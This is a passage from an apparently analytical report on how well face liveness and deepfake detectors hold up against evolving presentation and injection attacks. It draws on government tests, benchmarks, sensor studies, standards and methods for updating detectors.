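| Active systems tested | 6 | 6 |
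| Active systems that missed no attacks | 2 | 1 |
| Active systems within the BPCER limit | 0 | 2 |

The RIVR error rates are deliberately harsh. Incode, which had the second-lowest passive APCER, explains that the published figure is for the worst subtype of attack in the worst of three classes. This means a system can do well against elaborate fakes and still get a poor score. For example, Biometric Update's *Aware active and passive liveness tested in RIVR’s biometric PAD track* reports that the passive system from the American company Aware blocked every attack in class C, the most sophisticated class. Only Paravision's passive system met the APCER threshold, so Aware's must have missed too many of the simpler attacks.

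Worst-case scores suit a security analysis, but they are a poor guide to the share of attacks that would succeed in practice, because most criminals may not know which fake works best.

### Why the two rounds don't give a decay rate

The number of systems that missed no attacks fell from four to one in a year. But the two rounds differed in their attacks, entrants and thresholds, any of which could have caused the drop, so the table doesn't show whether detectors got worse.

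The attacks matter most, because a detector could have improved and still have had a higher APCER if the second set contained better masks. The published figure also depends on the worst subtype, so adding one difficult kind of fake could change it a lot, even if every other result stayed the same.

The entrants were different too, and DHS replaced their names with labels that it reassigned for the second round. "PAD-P9" was ID R&D's system in RIVTD, where it missed no attacks, and Paravision's in RIVR, where it missed 1.7%. The difference therefore doesn't show that a detector got worse.

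Only a few companies have revealed their results in both rounds. Biometric Update's *Paravision scores leading combined error rate in DHS S&T’s liveness detection demo* gives Paravision's APCER in RIVTD as 3.3%, so the rate fell by about half between rounds. Idemia's rose from zero to 3.3%. Neither change shows how quickly a defence decayed, because the companies could have updated their software or changed its settings between the rounds.

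The RIVR thresholds were also looser than those for RIVTD. Idemia met them with error rates of 3.3% and 4.8%, both of which would have been too high for RIVTD. Comparing how many systems passed each round would therefore be misleading even if the attacks and entrants had been identical.

The samples are also small, so the drop from two perfect attack scores to none is weak evidence of any change. In the first round, two of 15 passive systems had a perfect attack score. If each of the 12 systems in the second round had the same 2-in-15 chance, the probability that none would get a perfect score is (13/15)¹², or about 18%.

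DHS has since announced another round, RIVR-2. Kimery (2026), in *DHS expands RIVR testing to deepfakes, AI-generated IDs*, reports that it explicitly targets AI-generated identity documents and faces. Singal (2026), in *DHS puts numbers behind RIVR-2, details new deepfake testing*, describes tougher datasets and recurring tests, with plans to name suppliers in the RIVR-3 results. Names would make it possible to follow a supplier from one round to the next. Tougher datasets will make the tests more useful to buyers, but also make it harder to tell whether a higher error rate is due to a worse detector or a harder test.

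### Failures without an attacker

A detector can also fail in use because its genuine users behave differently from the people in the test. In *Robustness of Presentation Attack Detection in Remote Identity Validation Scenarios*, Howard, Plesh and colleagues (2026) measured this with nine commercial passive systems and 634 volunteers. Eight of the systems were already in use. The suppliers had set the systems to reject 1% of genuine users.

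The volunteers took pictures with three phones. In the baseline condition, a staff member guided them in good office light. In the second condition, the light was very dim. In the third, an app guided the volunteer and took the picture automatically, as it would in a real remote check. The researchers then asked how many systems kept their BPCER below 3% on all three phones:

| Condition | Systems that met the limit |
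|---|---:|
| Office light, with staff help | 7 of 9 |
| Automatic capture | 4 of 9 |
| Dim light, with staff help | 1 of 9 |

One system rejected no genuine users in office light, but in dim light it rejected 66% of them on an iPhone 14, 38% on a Google Pixel 7 and 4% on a Samsung Galaxy S22. The best system rejected no more than 2% on any phone in any condition.

Howard and colleagues also fitted a statistical model to separate the effect of lighting from differences between suppliers and phones. Dim light multiplied the odds of rejecting a genuine user by about four, and automatic capture doubled them. For a typical system, the predicted BPCER rose from 1.4% in office light to 2.8% with automatic capture and 5.4% in dim light.

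The study measured only false rejections, but these can weaken security indirectly. Nearly everyone who uses an identity check is genuine, so an operator hears far more complaints from rejected customers than reports of successful attacks. Howard and colleagues warn that this imbalance may push operators to make the system more lenient, which lets more attacks through even when the lighting is good. To an outside observer, the rise in successful attacks would look like an improvement in the fakes.

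### Certificates with no missed attacks

Many suppliers advertise certificates from iBeta, an American testing laboratory, that report an APCER of 0%. In RIVR, by contrast, only one of 18 systems caught every attack. Both results can be accurate because the tests measure different things.

A certificate covers the artefacts that the laboratory built for that evaluation, usually within fixed limits on time and cost. If testers try one kind of artefact 150 times and it never works, the miss rate for that kind could still be as high as about 2%. For an artefact outside the test, the miss rate could be anything up to 100%. The certificate also applies to one version of the software, and SAIC points out that changes after deployment can make a system worse without anyone noticing.

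Suppliers can also prepare for the published rules and fix problems before trying again, and they have little reason to advertise a failed evaluation. Certificates are therefore a useful minimum standard, but a poor sample of how products perform in general. They are probably best used to exclude the weakest products, such as a phone that unlocks for a printed photo.

Testing biometric systems against attacks is also becoming a legal requirement in Europe. Singal (2026), in *QTSPs face end-2026 deadline for biometric attack testing under eIDAS*, reports that qualified trust service providers, which issue legally recognised electronic signatures and similar credentials, have until the end of 2026 to comply. The rules cover presentation attacks, injection attacks and the accuracy of face matching. Mandatory testing should reduce the number of products with no serious defence, though a single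 test before a deadline can't show how well a product will resist later attacks.

### The longest record comes from fingerprints

The longest comparable series of tests is for fingerprints. The LivDet contests have taken place every two years since 2009, most recently in 2025. Organisers make fake fingers from materials such as gelatine, latex or silicone, and entrants try to distinguish the prints of these fakes from those of live fingers.

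The best overall accuracy in the contests was about 95.5% in 2015, 95.3% in 2017 and 96.2% in 2019. All three contests tested detectors on materials absent from the training data, and the 2017 contest also varied the skill of the people who made the fakes. In 2021 the organisers introduced fakes based on photos of the prints that people leave on their phone screens.

Nearly constant accuracy against changing fakes is some evidence that the field was keeping pace. But the winners were different programs, and the organisers supplied new training data for each contest. The series therefore shows what developers can achieve when they keep updating their detectors with recent examples, not how well the 2015 winner would have worked if it had stayed in use without updates until 2019.

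Even the comparison between winners is only approximate, because the organisers changed some of the sensors as well as the materials used to make the fakes. A sensor that makes fakes easier to detect could hide the effect of a material that makes them harder to detect.

### How to measure decay

Decay is the loss of accuracy that a fixed detector suffers as the attacks it meets change. To measure it, testers have to freeze a detector, including its threshold, and test it repeatedly on newly collected attacks. Let E(s, t) be the APCER of a detector frozen in year s on attacks collected in year t. The decay is then

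D = E(s, t) − E(s, s)

A separate measurement of the updated detector, E(t, t), shows whether its developers have kept pace. The following figures are invented to show the difference:

| | Attacks from 2024 | Attacks from 2026 |
|---|---:|---:|
| Detector frozen in 2024 | 2% | 9% |
| Detector updated in 2026 | 2% | 3% |

The old detector's APCER has risen from 2% to 9%, but updating it brings the rate down to 3%. A contest that tested only current products would show just the rise from 2% to 3%, which leaves out most of the old detector's decline. A consumer test of old phones might show the 9% rate without showing that a better defence was available.

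The old attacks have to stay in the test as a control. If the frozen detector's error rate on them also changes, something in the equipment or procedure is different. The old attacks also need to stay secret, so that developers can't train on them. Testers should collect new genuine presentations as well, because new phones could raise the BPCER even if the attacks stayed the same.

The measured decay also depends on how testers choose the new attacks. If they pick the hardest ones each year, they will measure decay against determined opponents. Attacks that services have caught in use would better represent ordinary fraud, but they leave out successful attacks that nobody noticed. Either choice could be reasonable, as long as it stays the same from year to year.

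Such a test would also need about 1,100 independent attacks in each round to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise in APCER from 2% to 4% at the usual 5% significance level. RIVTD had roughly that many attacks in total, but it divided them among several kinds of attack, and repeated attempts with the same mask are not independent.

The DHS tests already have much of what this requires, including private data, newly recruited volunteers and several kinds of attack. They would also need to keep the exact software from one round and run it again in the next, alongside the supplier's latest version. This would be easiest for passive systems, because they can process stored images. For an active system, new volunteers would have to use the old version on phones that could still run it.

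## What changed when attackers could generate faces?

Photos, screens and masks have to be in front of a camera, and most PAD looks for the traces this leaves. A generated face doesn't have to exist as a physical object at all. Face-swap programs replace one person's face in a video with another's, and newer programs can make a moving, talking face from a single photo. An attacker can then feed the resulting video file into the system in place of the camera's output, which is a kind of injection attack.

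### What disappears from the picture

*Virtual camera detection* (2025) describes a genuine check and two kinds of injection through a virtual camera:

| | Path of the video |
|---|---|
| Genuine user | Live face → camera → liveness detector → face recogniser |
| Prepared fake | Generated video → virtual camera → liveness detector → face recogniser |
| Live face swap | Attacker's face → camera → face-swap program → virtual camera → liveness detector → face recogniser |

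Injected video has no printing dots, moiré or tablet edge, because no camera has filmed a print or a screen. Ma, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *UniAttackData+*, note that this makes digital fakes harder to spot than physical ones. Networks that estimate depth from a single picture also lose the cue they rely on, because a good face swap has the shading and perspective of a solid head. Active checks become weaker too, since in a live face swap the account owner's face blinks and turns whenever the attacker does.

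Deepfake detectors look for flaws that generation can leave in a face, such as a seam where the new face meets the original head, warped features, or faint regular patterns. Early detectors also looked for unnatural blinking, but newer generators have largely removed that flaw (Richings, Leblanc and colleagues, 2025, *Performance Decay in Deepfake Detection*).

### How often do criminals use generated faces?

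In early 2024, Hong Kong police described a case in which fraudsters had used eight lost identity cards to make 90 loan applications and 54 bank account registrations. On at least 20 occasions, they used deepfakes of the cardholders to trick face recognition. A deepfake can be played on a screen in front of the camera, so this doesn't by itself show that they injected the videos.

Official figures on the frequency of deepfake attacks are scarce. FinCEN, the US Treasury's financial-crime unit, warned in November 2024 that banks had been reporting more suspected deepfakes since 2023, but it gave no rate.

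Most of the growth figures come from companies that sell detection. *Deepfake-Eval-2024* (Chandra, Lee and colleagues, 2025) repeats one from the identity-checking company Sum and Substance, which reported that the number of deepfakes detected in fraud rose fourfold between 2023 and 2024. That number also rises when a company gains customers or improves its detector, so it doesn't show that deepfakes make up a larger share of fraud. ID Tech Wire's *New standard introduced for assessing biometric injection attacks* also cites suppliers as the source for the reported rise in injection attacks.

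### From laboratory fakes to real ones

Deepfake detection is the closest test of whether a detector can keep pace with an improving generator. New image and video generators appear every few months, while printers and masks change slowly.

Detectors did well at first. *FaceForensics++* (2019) introduced a large public dataset of manipulated face videos and concluded that trained detectors could recognise the best manipulations of the time, even in low-quality video where people struggled. *Complement Face Forensic Detection and Localization with FacialLandmarks* (2019) reported a detector with 96.6% accuracy on the dataset's uncompressed videos.

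Facebook's Deepfake Detection Challenge (DFDC) of 2020 was much harder. Teams trained their detectors on the organisers' videos, and the final ranking used 10,000 hidden videos. *The DeepFake Detection Challenge (DFDC) Dataset* (2020) explains that this hidden set combined videos from outside the project with new DFDC videos of people the detectors hadn't seen. Facebook announced best scores of about 83% on the public test videos and 65% on the hidden ones.

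The ranking used log loss, which penalises confident mistakes:

log loss = −(1/N) × Σ ln pᵢ

N is the number of videos, and pᵢ is the probability that the detector gave to the correct answer for video i. A program that always answers 0.5 scores ln 2, or about 0.69. On the hidden set, 40% of submissions did worse than that. They may still have ranked fakes above genuine videos more often than not, because the score heavily penalizes confident mistakes. Giving a probability of 99% to the wrong answer adds a loss of 4.6, more than six answers of 0.5 combined.

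Chandra and colleagues then collected media that people had shared in 2024. Their benchmark has 45 hours of video, 56.5 hours of audio and 1,975 images, which users of social media and of a free detection service had flagged as possible fakes. They tested published detectors unchanged, then trained them further on 60% of the new data and retested them on the rest. The table gives the AUC in percent for the video and image detectors.

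| Detector | Medium | Original tests | Fakes from 2024 | After further training |
|---|---|---:|---:|---:|
| GenConViT | Video | 96 | 63 | 82 |
| FTCN | Video | 87 | 50 | 71 |
| StyleFlow | Video | 95 | 51 | 56 |
| UFD | Image | 94 | 56 | 56 |
| DistilDIRE | Image | 99 | 52 | 56 |
| NPR | Image | 98 | 53 | 73 |

Five of the six detectors were close to guessing on the new data. People often submitted items because they couldn't tell if the items were real, so this collection is probably harder than a random sample of fakes. Further training helped some detectors a lot and others hardly at all. The best commercial detectors had an AUC of 79% on video and 90% on images. After further training, GenConViT roughly matched the commercial video result. Chandra and colleagues suggest that the companies' advantage may come mainly from their training data.

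In *Fit for Purpose?*, Lin, Lin and colleagues (2025) ran a similar test on 232 images and 173 videos from political incidents between 2018 and September 2025. The best academic detectors had an AUC of 74.8% on images and 73.7% on video, compared with 96.2% and 78.0% for the best commercial detectors. OpenAI's general-purpose model GPT-5 did better than any of the specialised tools, with 96.6% on images and 85.3% on video. Lin and colleagues suggest that paid models like GPT-5 may benefit from looking things up online, so some of these scores could reflect fact-checking as well as evidence in the images and videos.

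Accuracy is misleading here because about 86% of the images and 82% of the videos were fake, so a program that labelled everything fake would achieve those scores. All three commercial video tools were less accurate than such a program. Incode's image tool was 91% accurate, but its AUC was only 53%.

### Which losses come from new generators?

A deepfake on social media may come from a newer generator than one in a laboratory dataset, and someone may also have compressed, cropped or edited it. To measure how each difference affects detection, researchers have to change one at a time.

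FaceForensics++ contains the same videos at three compression levels, so it can be used to measure how compression affects a detector. The detector that was 96.6% accurate on uncompressed videos was 94.9% accurate after light compression and 89.3% after heavy compression. In *Celeb-DF++* (2025), a benchmark with 22 ways of generating fakes, compression lowered the video-level scores of a group of detectors by 2.2% on average at a moderate setting and 7.5% at a stronger one.

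Lin and colleagues added more blur, compression and other changes to the political fakes, and most detectors' AUCs changed by less than a tenth. This is probably because social media sites had already compressed the files. The test therefore doesn't show how much that first compression had lowered the AUCs.

The Robust Deepfake Detection challenge at NTIRE 2026, an image-processing workshop, also tested mainly how well detectors handled damaged images. *Robust Deepfake Detection, NTIRE 2026 Challenge* (Hopf, Timofte and colleagues, 2026) describes test images with noise, blur, compression, colour filters and faint overlays. The fakes came from a few face-swapping and face-editing methods. Teams could train on any public data but had only 24 hours with the unlabelled test images. The organisers then ran the top seven programs on a second, private set that added one more way of making fakes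 and two more kinds of damage.

The winner's AUC was 92.2% on the first set and 91.7% on the second. The AUCs of the other six fell by between 0.8 and 8 points. So even the best detector made many errors on badly damaged images, although most fakes were of known kinds. The weakest final entry, which trained only a simple classifier on top of a frozen DINOv3 network, had an AUC of 60%. The same approach had worked poorly for face anti-spoofing.

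Richings and colleagues, at Britain's Alan Turing Institute, tested the effect of newer generators more directly. They used two versions of DeepSpeak, a dataset of people talking to a webcam. Its makers released the first version in August 2024 and generated the second in April 2025. The two versions show different people, and no exact generator appears in both.

| Trained on | Tested on | Fakes missed (%) | Genuine videos flagged (%) | AUC (%) |
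|---|---|---:|---:|---:|
| 2024 version | 2024 version | 1.3 | 2.7 | 99.7 |
| 2024 version | 2025 version | 35.8 | 4.2 | 90.2 |
| 2025 version | 2025 version | 0.8 | 0.3 | 99.8 |
| 2025 version | 2024 version | 2.2 | 24.2 | 94.5 |

This is close to the measurement of decay described in the previous section. The share of fakes that the old detector missed rose by 34.5 percentage points in well under a year, while a detector trained on the new fakes missed fewer than 1% of them. The new fakes still contained plenty of evidence that they were fake, but the old detector hadn't learned to use it.

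The 34.5 points can't be treated as a standard rate of decay, though, because the test videos changed in other ways. The 2025 version added avatars, a new kind of fake that animates a single photo. Avatars made up 729 of its 1,416 fake test videos, so they could in principle account for all of the roughly 507 fakes the old detector missed. Richings and colleagues don't give the old detector's miss rate for each kind of fake. The genuine videos had also changed, as the last row of the table shows. The newer detector flagged 24% of the genuine videos from 2024, which better fakes can't explain.

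In the same experiment, the best way to update the detector with new videos of only a few dozen people was to adjust the old one. With about 100 people or more, starting from a general-purpose image network worked better. When researchers can't run a new generator themselves, collecting videos of that many people may take longer than training the detector.

### Tests by release date

*Generalizable AI-Generated Image Detection with Embedding-Space Explanations* (2026) covers 33 generators that mostly create whole pictures rather than swapping faces. It compares its own detector, FOX, with four others retrained on the same data, including DINO-MAC, which won the NTIRE deepfake challenge. The table splits the generators at December 2024. The figures for the older group follow from the averages the paper reports.

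| Detector | AUC on 19 older generators (%) | AUC on 14 newer generators (%) | Change |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| SPAI | 82.0 | 82.5 | +0.5 |
| RINE | 87.0 | 83.7 | −3.3 |
| B-Free | 93.7 | 88.8 | −4.9 |
| DINO-MAC | 95.8 | 85.6 | −10.2 |
| FOX | 98.1 | 93.4 | −4.7 |

Four of the five detectors did worse on the newer generators, but none fell close to chance. SPAI hardly changed, mainly because it was already the weakest on the older generators. DINO-MAC declined the most, so winning a test on damaged images did not prevent a decline on new generators.

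Images that people shared online show a similar trend. *The Synthetic Media Shift* (2026) tested three detectors and three vision-language models on 10,866 AI-generated images from 2023 to 2025 and on authentic images from the same years. All six caught a smaller share of the fakes over time, while their false alarms stayed fairly level. Newer generators are a more likely cause than heavier compression by the websites, which would probably have changed the results for authentic images too.

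Other studies disagree about how much a generator's release date matters. *The Calibrated Deepfake Trust Score (CDTS)* (2026) tested a detector on 21 generators from 2016 to 2024 and found a correlation of only −0.30 between a generator's date and the detector's performance, which would explain about 9% of the variation. The researchers had expected the detector's confidence scores to become less reliable with newer generators, but they found no separate effect of date once they accounted for how well the detector handled each generator. The detector was good at identifying face swaps, and its scores stayed fairly reliable on those from 2016 to 2023.

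*Revisiting Deepfake Detection* (2025) reported much worse results. It trained detectors on generators in order of release and tested them on later ones. Within three steps, even detectors trained with the best method did no better than chance.

These results are compatible if a detector's accuracy depends mostly on how much a new generator differs from those in its training data. A newer face-swap program may leave much the same traces as its predecessor, while one that works in a new way may leave quite different ones. Chandra and colleagues found evidence of this in video from diffusion models, which generate pictures by gradually removing noise. Two older detectors were on average 21.3% less accurate on these videos than on others. After further training on data that included diffusion videos, the gap fell to 5.4%.

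Compression alone usually lowers a detector's score by a few points, while a new generator lowers it by anywhere from almost nothing to more than 30 points. The DFDC hidden test and the collections of fakes found in circulation combined both changes with new people, languages and editing, so nobody can attribute the whole drop to better generators.

A benchmark has to keep adding generators to measure this loss. *AIGI-26* (2026) notes that a benchmark's scores reflect the generator versions available when it was built. *AI-GenBench* (Pellegrini, Cozzolino and colleagues, 2025) adds 36 generators in order of release and tests each detector on generators newer than those it has trained on. *NTIRE 2026 Challenge on Robust AI-Generated Image Detection in the Wild* (2026), which reports on a second NTIRE contest using more than 250,000 images, concludes that detectors have improved substantially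 but have not yet solved the problem.

### One detector for physical and digital attacks

An identity service has to detect both masks and deepfakes, but researchers have mostly developed separate detectors for them. In 2025 Ma and colleagues ran a contest for detectors that handle both. Their dataset, UniAttackData+, has 18,250 genuine videos of 2,875 people and 679,097 fakes. The fakes cover 14 kinds of physical attack, including prints, screens and masks, and 40 kinds of digital attack. The digital attacks include face swaps, wholly generated faces, and adversarial examples, which are images altered slightly to mislead a recogniser.

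Teams trained their detectors on relatively simple attacks, and the organisers tested them on more advanced ones. The threshold came from a separate development set. Of 137 teams, 12 reached the final. The ranking used the average of two error rates, APCER (the share of attacks accepted) and BPCER (the share of genuine users rejected).

The winner, from Tencent and Shanghai Jiao Tong University, had an average error of 0.144%, and the runner-up, TeleAI, had 0.178%. ID R&D was fourth with 2.1% and Incode sixth with 8.1%, although both had done well in the government's tests of physical attacks. The last-place finalist had 32.8%.

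Both leading teams adapted CLIP and made extra training data. The winner rebuilt pictures with an autoencoder, which kept the scene the same, so the network had to learn the texture that the generator leaves. TeleAI used three face generators to make more digital fakes and another program to imitate resin masks. This probably helped them prepare for the advanced attacks, which were absent from the official training data.

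The top scores warrant some caution. The organisers also list an equal error rate (EER) of 6.22% for the winner, whose average error was 0.144%. If both figures came from the same videos, the EER could be at most twice the average error, or 0.288%, so they presumably come from different data.

The third-placed team, with 0.53%, compared all the unlabelled test videos with 13 known genuine ones and labelled the 100 closest as genuine. An operator such as a bank couldn't do this, because it has to judge each customer on arrival and can't wait to collect a full set of videos to compare.

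The fakes also come from just three existing collections of recordings, so they may share marks that detectors could learn. The published results don't separate physical from digital attacks, and most of the fakes in the dataset are digital, so a low average error could hide a weakness against masks.

### Checking the path as well as the picture

How an attacker makes a fake is separate from how it reaches the system. If an attacker plays a deepfake on a phone in front of a real camera, PAD may still detect the screen. An attacker can also inject a genuine recording of the account owner. It has no generated face and no trace of a screen, so a deepfake detector and passive PAD may both find nothing wrong with it.

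Injection attack detection therefore checks where the video came from as well as what it shows. It can check whether the camera is a physical device, whether the app is running on a real phone or an emulator (software that imitates a phone), and whether another program has altered the video on its way to the service. It can also compare the timing of the frames and the technical details of the file with what that model of camera normally produces.

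These checks often run on a device the attacker owns, so the attacker may be able to falsify the results unless protected hardware in the phone authenticates them. Even a service that blocks injection completely still needs PAD, because the attacker can go back to holding a screen in front of the camera. ANSSI and BSI, the French and German cybersecurity agencies, therefore advise that remote identity checks by video must include both PAD and injection detection.

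### Standards for injection tests

A PAD certificate gives little information about injection, because the testers only show artefacts to the camera. CEN, a European standards body, covers injection in *Biometric data injection attack detection* (2024), also known as CEN/TS 18099. It approved the specification for provisional use in October 2024, initially for three years. The Swedish edition, SIS's *Biometric data injection attack detection* (2026), explains that laboratories must also test whether the system accepts legitimate users, so a product can't pass by rejecting everyone. The specification excludes presentation attacks, which have their own standard, so a product needs two separate evaluations to cover both routes. It also does not assess the cryptography in protected hardware.

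ISO/IEC 25456, an international successor, is being developed. Biometric Update's *ISO biometric injection attack detection standard on the way* reports that ISO took up the project after a vote that closed in December 2024, using the CEN document as a starting point. A joint group of biometrics and information security experts is writing the standard, because injection is partly an ordinary computer security problem. The first working draft (ISO/IEC, 2025) went out for comment in April 2025.

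In July 2026 the standard was still in development, and CEN's was the only one in use, according to Biometric Update's *EAB previews biometric injection attack detection standardization developments*. The experts were discussing a minimum list of injection methods that every test should cover. Such a list would make results easier to compare, but suppliers could prepare for the methods on it, as they do for PAD certificates.

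In the EU, the dates depend on which rules apply. Singal reports that the end-2026 deadline for trust service providers comes from ETSI, another European standards body. ETSI (2025) published the current version of its identity-proofing requirements, TS 119 461, in February 2025. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2025/1566* (2025) makes that version, with some changes, the reference standard for checking who receives a qualified certificate under eIDAS, the EU's law on electronic identification. The regulation applies from 19 August 2027, more than seven months after the ETSI deadline.

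## What did the longer-lasting defences have in common?

No face login system in the public record has withstood every attack for long, but some have kept attacks difficult for years. Defeating Face ID, for instance, took a custom-made mask, while many newer phones could still be unlocked with a printed photo. Phone makers don't publish how often attackers succeed, so most of the evidence about what makes a defence last comes from laboratory experiments.

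### What depth, infrared and heat add

To fool an ordinary camera, a fake needs the right colours and texture. If the system also measures depth, infrared light and heat, the fake must also have the right shape, reflections and temperature. The Idiap Research Institute in Switzerland built a dataset called WMCA to measure how much these extra measurements help. *Biometric Face Presentation Attack Detection with Multi-Channel Convolutional Neural Network* (2019) describes its 1,679 ten-second recordings, of which 347 show genuine faces. The researchers recorded colour, depth and near-infrared with an Intel camera and heat with a small thermal camera made for phones, both fairly cheap consumer devices. They warmed the masks and mannequin heads with a blower to make them harder to detect.

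Their detector, MC-CNN, starts from a network that already recognises faces. It turns the picture from each of four sensors into 256 numbers, joins the four lists, and uses them to classify the face as real or fake. The researchers retrained only the earliest layers, which respond to simple patterns, and the final layers, which make the decision. When they retrained most of the network on this small dataset, the detector accepted nearly every attack.

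The table compares MC-CNN with three detectors that use colour alone. The researchers set every threshold to reject 1% of genuine recordings in a separate tuning set.

| Input | Detector | Attacks accepted (%) | Genuine rejected (%) |
|---|---|---:|---:|
| Colour | Image quality measures | 87.5 | 0 |
| Colour | Texture features | 35.3 | 1.7 |
| Colour | FASNet, a deep network | 17.2 | 5.7 |
| Depth | MC-CNN | 11.8 | 0.3 |
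| Near-infrared | MC-CNN | 5.0 | 0 |
| Thermal | MC-CNN | 3.1 | 0.6 |
| Greyscale, depth and near-infrared | MC-CNN | 2.1 | 0 |
| All four | MC-CNN | 0.6 | 0 |

The sensors explain only part of the gain. When the researchers ran a separate texture detector on each of the four channels and averaged the scores, the combination accepted 6.4% of attacks, about ten times as many as MC-CNN did.

They then left one kind of attack at a time out of the training data. MC-CNN accepted none of the unseen prints, screens, paper masks or mannequin heads, and it accepted 0.6% of the rigid masks and 5% of the flexible ones. A detector that has learned from prints to reject flat faces can also reject screens. But MC-CNN accepted 84% of the unseen disguise glasses, some of which had fake eyes. The rest of the attacker's face was live, and in most channels the glasses looked like ordinary spectacles.

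### Why short-wave infrared helped more

In *A Comprehensive Evaluation on Multi-channel Biometric Face Presentation Attack Detection*, George, Geissbühler and Marcel (2022) repeated the experiment with HQ-WMCA, a dataset recorded with better cameras that adds makeup and tattoos. It also adds short-wave infrared, which has longer wavelengths than near-infrared. Skin contains a lot of water, which absorbs light strongly at around 1,450 nanometres, so a mask that matches skin in colour can look quite different at that wavelength.

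The table gives the average of the two error rates for attacks that the detector had not seen in training. The last column covers all eight kinds of attack in the test.

| Sensors | Flexible mask | Rigid mask | Glasses | Makeup | Tattoo | Average (%) |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Colour | 11.0 | 28.2 | 49.3 | 32.3 | 46.4 | 21.2 |
| Colour, depth, thermal, near-infrared | 4.2 | 33.3 | 50.0 | 41.7 | 38.0 | 20.9 |
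| Colour, near-infrared | 13.5 | 29.6 | 41.4 | 46.2 | 2.4 | 16.7 |
| Short-wave infrared | 0.0 | 3.0 | 44.6 | 38.6 | 47.3 | 16.6 |
| Colour, short-wave infrared | 0.3 | 1.2 | 0.5 | 23.1 | 27.4 | 6.9 |

Adding depth, thermal and near-infrared sensors to colour barely changed the average, although the same kinds of sensor had helped a lot on WMCA. Glasses, makeup and tattoos sit on a live face, so the depth and temperature readings mostly match those of a real face. With the extra sensors, the detector even did worse on rigid masks. That may be due to chance or overfitting, since each added sensor gives the network more accidental features of a small dataset to learn. Some of the tests are also very small, with only 24 recordings of tattoos and 36 of glasses.

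The short-wave camera cost about $31,500, compared with $1,300 for the colour camera, but a cheaper version may be enough. George and colleagues got an average error of 6.8% from colour plus the single wavelength of 1,450 nanometres. On known attacks, shrinking the images to a tenth of their width and height hardly changed the errors. The short-wave camera may not be necessary for impersonation attacks, since a detector using colour and near-infrared made no errors on those in HQ-WMCA when it had trained on the same kinds.

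Many systems will still have only a colour camera. In *Decoupled Representation Learning for Face Presentation Attack Detection under Smart Glass Capture*, Ramachandra, Vetrekar and colleagues (2026) note that cost and complexity limit the use of 3D and multispectral sensors, and the smart glasses in their study record only colour. *Multi-Modal Face Anti-Spoofing via Cross-Modal Feature Transitions* (2025) trains a network to estimate infrared and depth features from the colour image, to compensate for missing sensors. This may teach the network to use colour better, but it adds no new measurement of the face.

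Colour detectors have improved since the Idiap experiments. CPG-PAD, a detector by Zhang and colleagues that uses written descriptions of attacks, averaged 0.8% error on obfuscation makeup it hadn't seen, compared with 14.8% for an earlier baseline. But it had trained on 13 other kinds of attack, and the test used a different dataset, so the result doesn't show that software can now replace the extra sensors.

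### Challenges that a recording can't answer

An attacker can prepare a blinking video in advance, but an unpredictable request is harder to prepare for. Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2024), in *Principles of Designing Robust Remote Face Anti-Spoofing Systems*, recommend sending a random signal into the scene and checking how it comes back. With coloured light, this works roughly as follows:

1. The service's server picks a random sequence of colours.
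2. The phone's screen flashes them while the camera films the user.
3. The server checks whether the light on the face changes in the same order, and whether it falls as it would on a solid head.

Eight flashes, each in one of four colours, can form 65,536 sequences, so a stored recording would almost never contain the right one. The check can also expose a flat photo, because light falls differently on paper than on a nose and cheeks.

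The colour sequence stops being secret once the screen shows it, so an attacker with a fast enough face-swap program could read the colours and add matching light to the fake. Xu and colleagues at Amazon acknowledge that attackers may manipulate the colour signal and that real-time deepfakes can respond to movement requests. The protection therefore depends on how quickly and accurately an attacker can simulate the response. Infrared signals are invisible to the user and harder to copy with ordinary equipment.

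Xu and colleagues judge a combination of random signals and user movement to be the most secure design, but they tested only passive detectors that examine single images. Government tests of movement challenges have had mixed results. The only active system in RIVR that caught every attack also rejected too many genuine users.

### A camera the service can trust

Random challenges help to show that a video is new, and trusted hardware helps to show that it came from a real camera. A protected chip in the camera can sign each picture with a secret cryptographic key, and the server can check the signature. If an attacker substitutes another file, the signature won't match.

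Xu and colleagues consider camera signatures the best solution to injected recordings, but they require cooperation between the makers of cameras, operating systems, apps and identity checks, which had yet to happen when the paper was written in 2024. A company that makes both the phone and its login software can do this much more easily than a bank whose customers use hundreds of different devices. The signature only proves which camera took the picture, so a picture of a mask taken with a trusted camera also gets a valid signature.

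### Updating a detector without losing old skills

Sensors and challenges slow attackers down, but the detector still needs updates. According to *Foundation and Multimodal Large Language Models for Face Presentation and Morph Attack* (2026), detectors validated on one generation of attacks routinely do worse on the next. The detector can be trained further on examples of the new attack, but this changes the same numbers in the network that encode what it learned about the old ones, so it may get worse at detecting those, a problem called catastrophic forgetting.

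Training on old and new examples together reduces the problem, but the developer may no longer have the old ones. Faces are personal data, and privacy law can prevent a company from keeping them. Researchers lose access too. Privacy problems made the original SiW-M dataset unavailable, and its makers had to release a successor.

*Multi-domain Learning for Updating Face Anti-spoofing Models* (Guo, Liu and colleagues, 2022) tested how well a detector can be updated with new data alone. The original detector had trained on 4,983 videos. The new data contained mannequin heads, cosmetic makeup and funny-eye glasses. The table shows the share of attacks each version caught at a threshold that flagged 0.5% of genuine faces.

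| Version | Old attacks caught (%) | New attacks caught (%) |
|---|---:|---:|
| Original detector | 97.2 | 63.1 |
| Trained further on new data | 86.4 | 88.7 |
| FAS-wrapper, new data only | 91.5 | 87.6 |
| Trained on old and new data | 92.1 | 86.5 |

The FAS-wrapper method uses two teacher models: the original detector and a copy trained further on the new data. It trains the updated detector to produce internal features like those of both. It also marks the parts of each picture that the original detector identifies as fake, and penalises the updated detector for relying on different parts. This recovered about half of the performance on old attacks that ordinary further training had lost, but reduced performance on new attacks by about one percentage point.

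Training a detector on new customers can make it forget more than training it on new attacks. In another test, the new data contained many more people over 50. Ordinary further training cut the share of old attacks caught from 97.2% to 63.0%. With FAS-wrapper the share was still only 74.4%, compared with 82.6% after training on all the data. An operator who checked the updated detector only on its new customers would have missed this loss.

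*Rehearsal-Free Domain Continual Face Anti-Spoofing* (2023) tested a longer series. A detector trained on three large datasets was updated ten times, each time with just 50 genuine and 50 fake frames from a new dataset. Forgetting was especially sharp when a dataset of masks followed three datasets of prints and screens. The detector regained some lost ability when a later dataset resembled an earlier one.

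One standard remedy, elastic weight consolidation, penalises changes to the numbers that mattered most for earlier data:

L = L_new + ½ × Σ Fᵢ (θᵢ − θᵢ*)²

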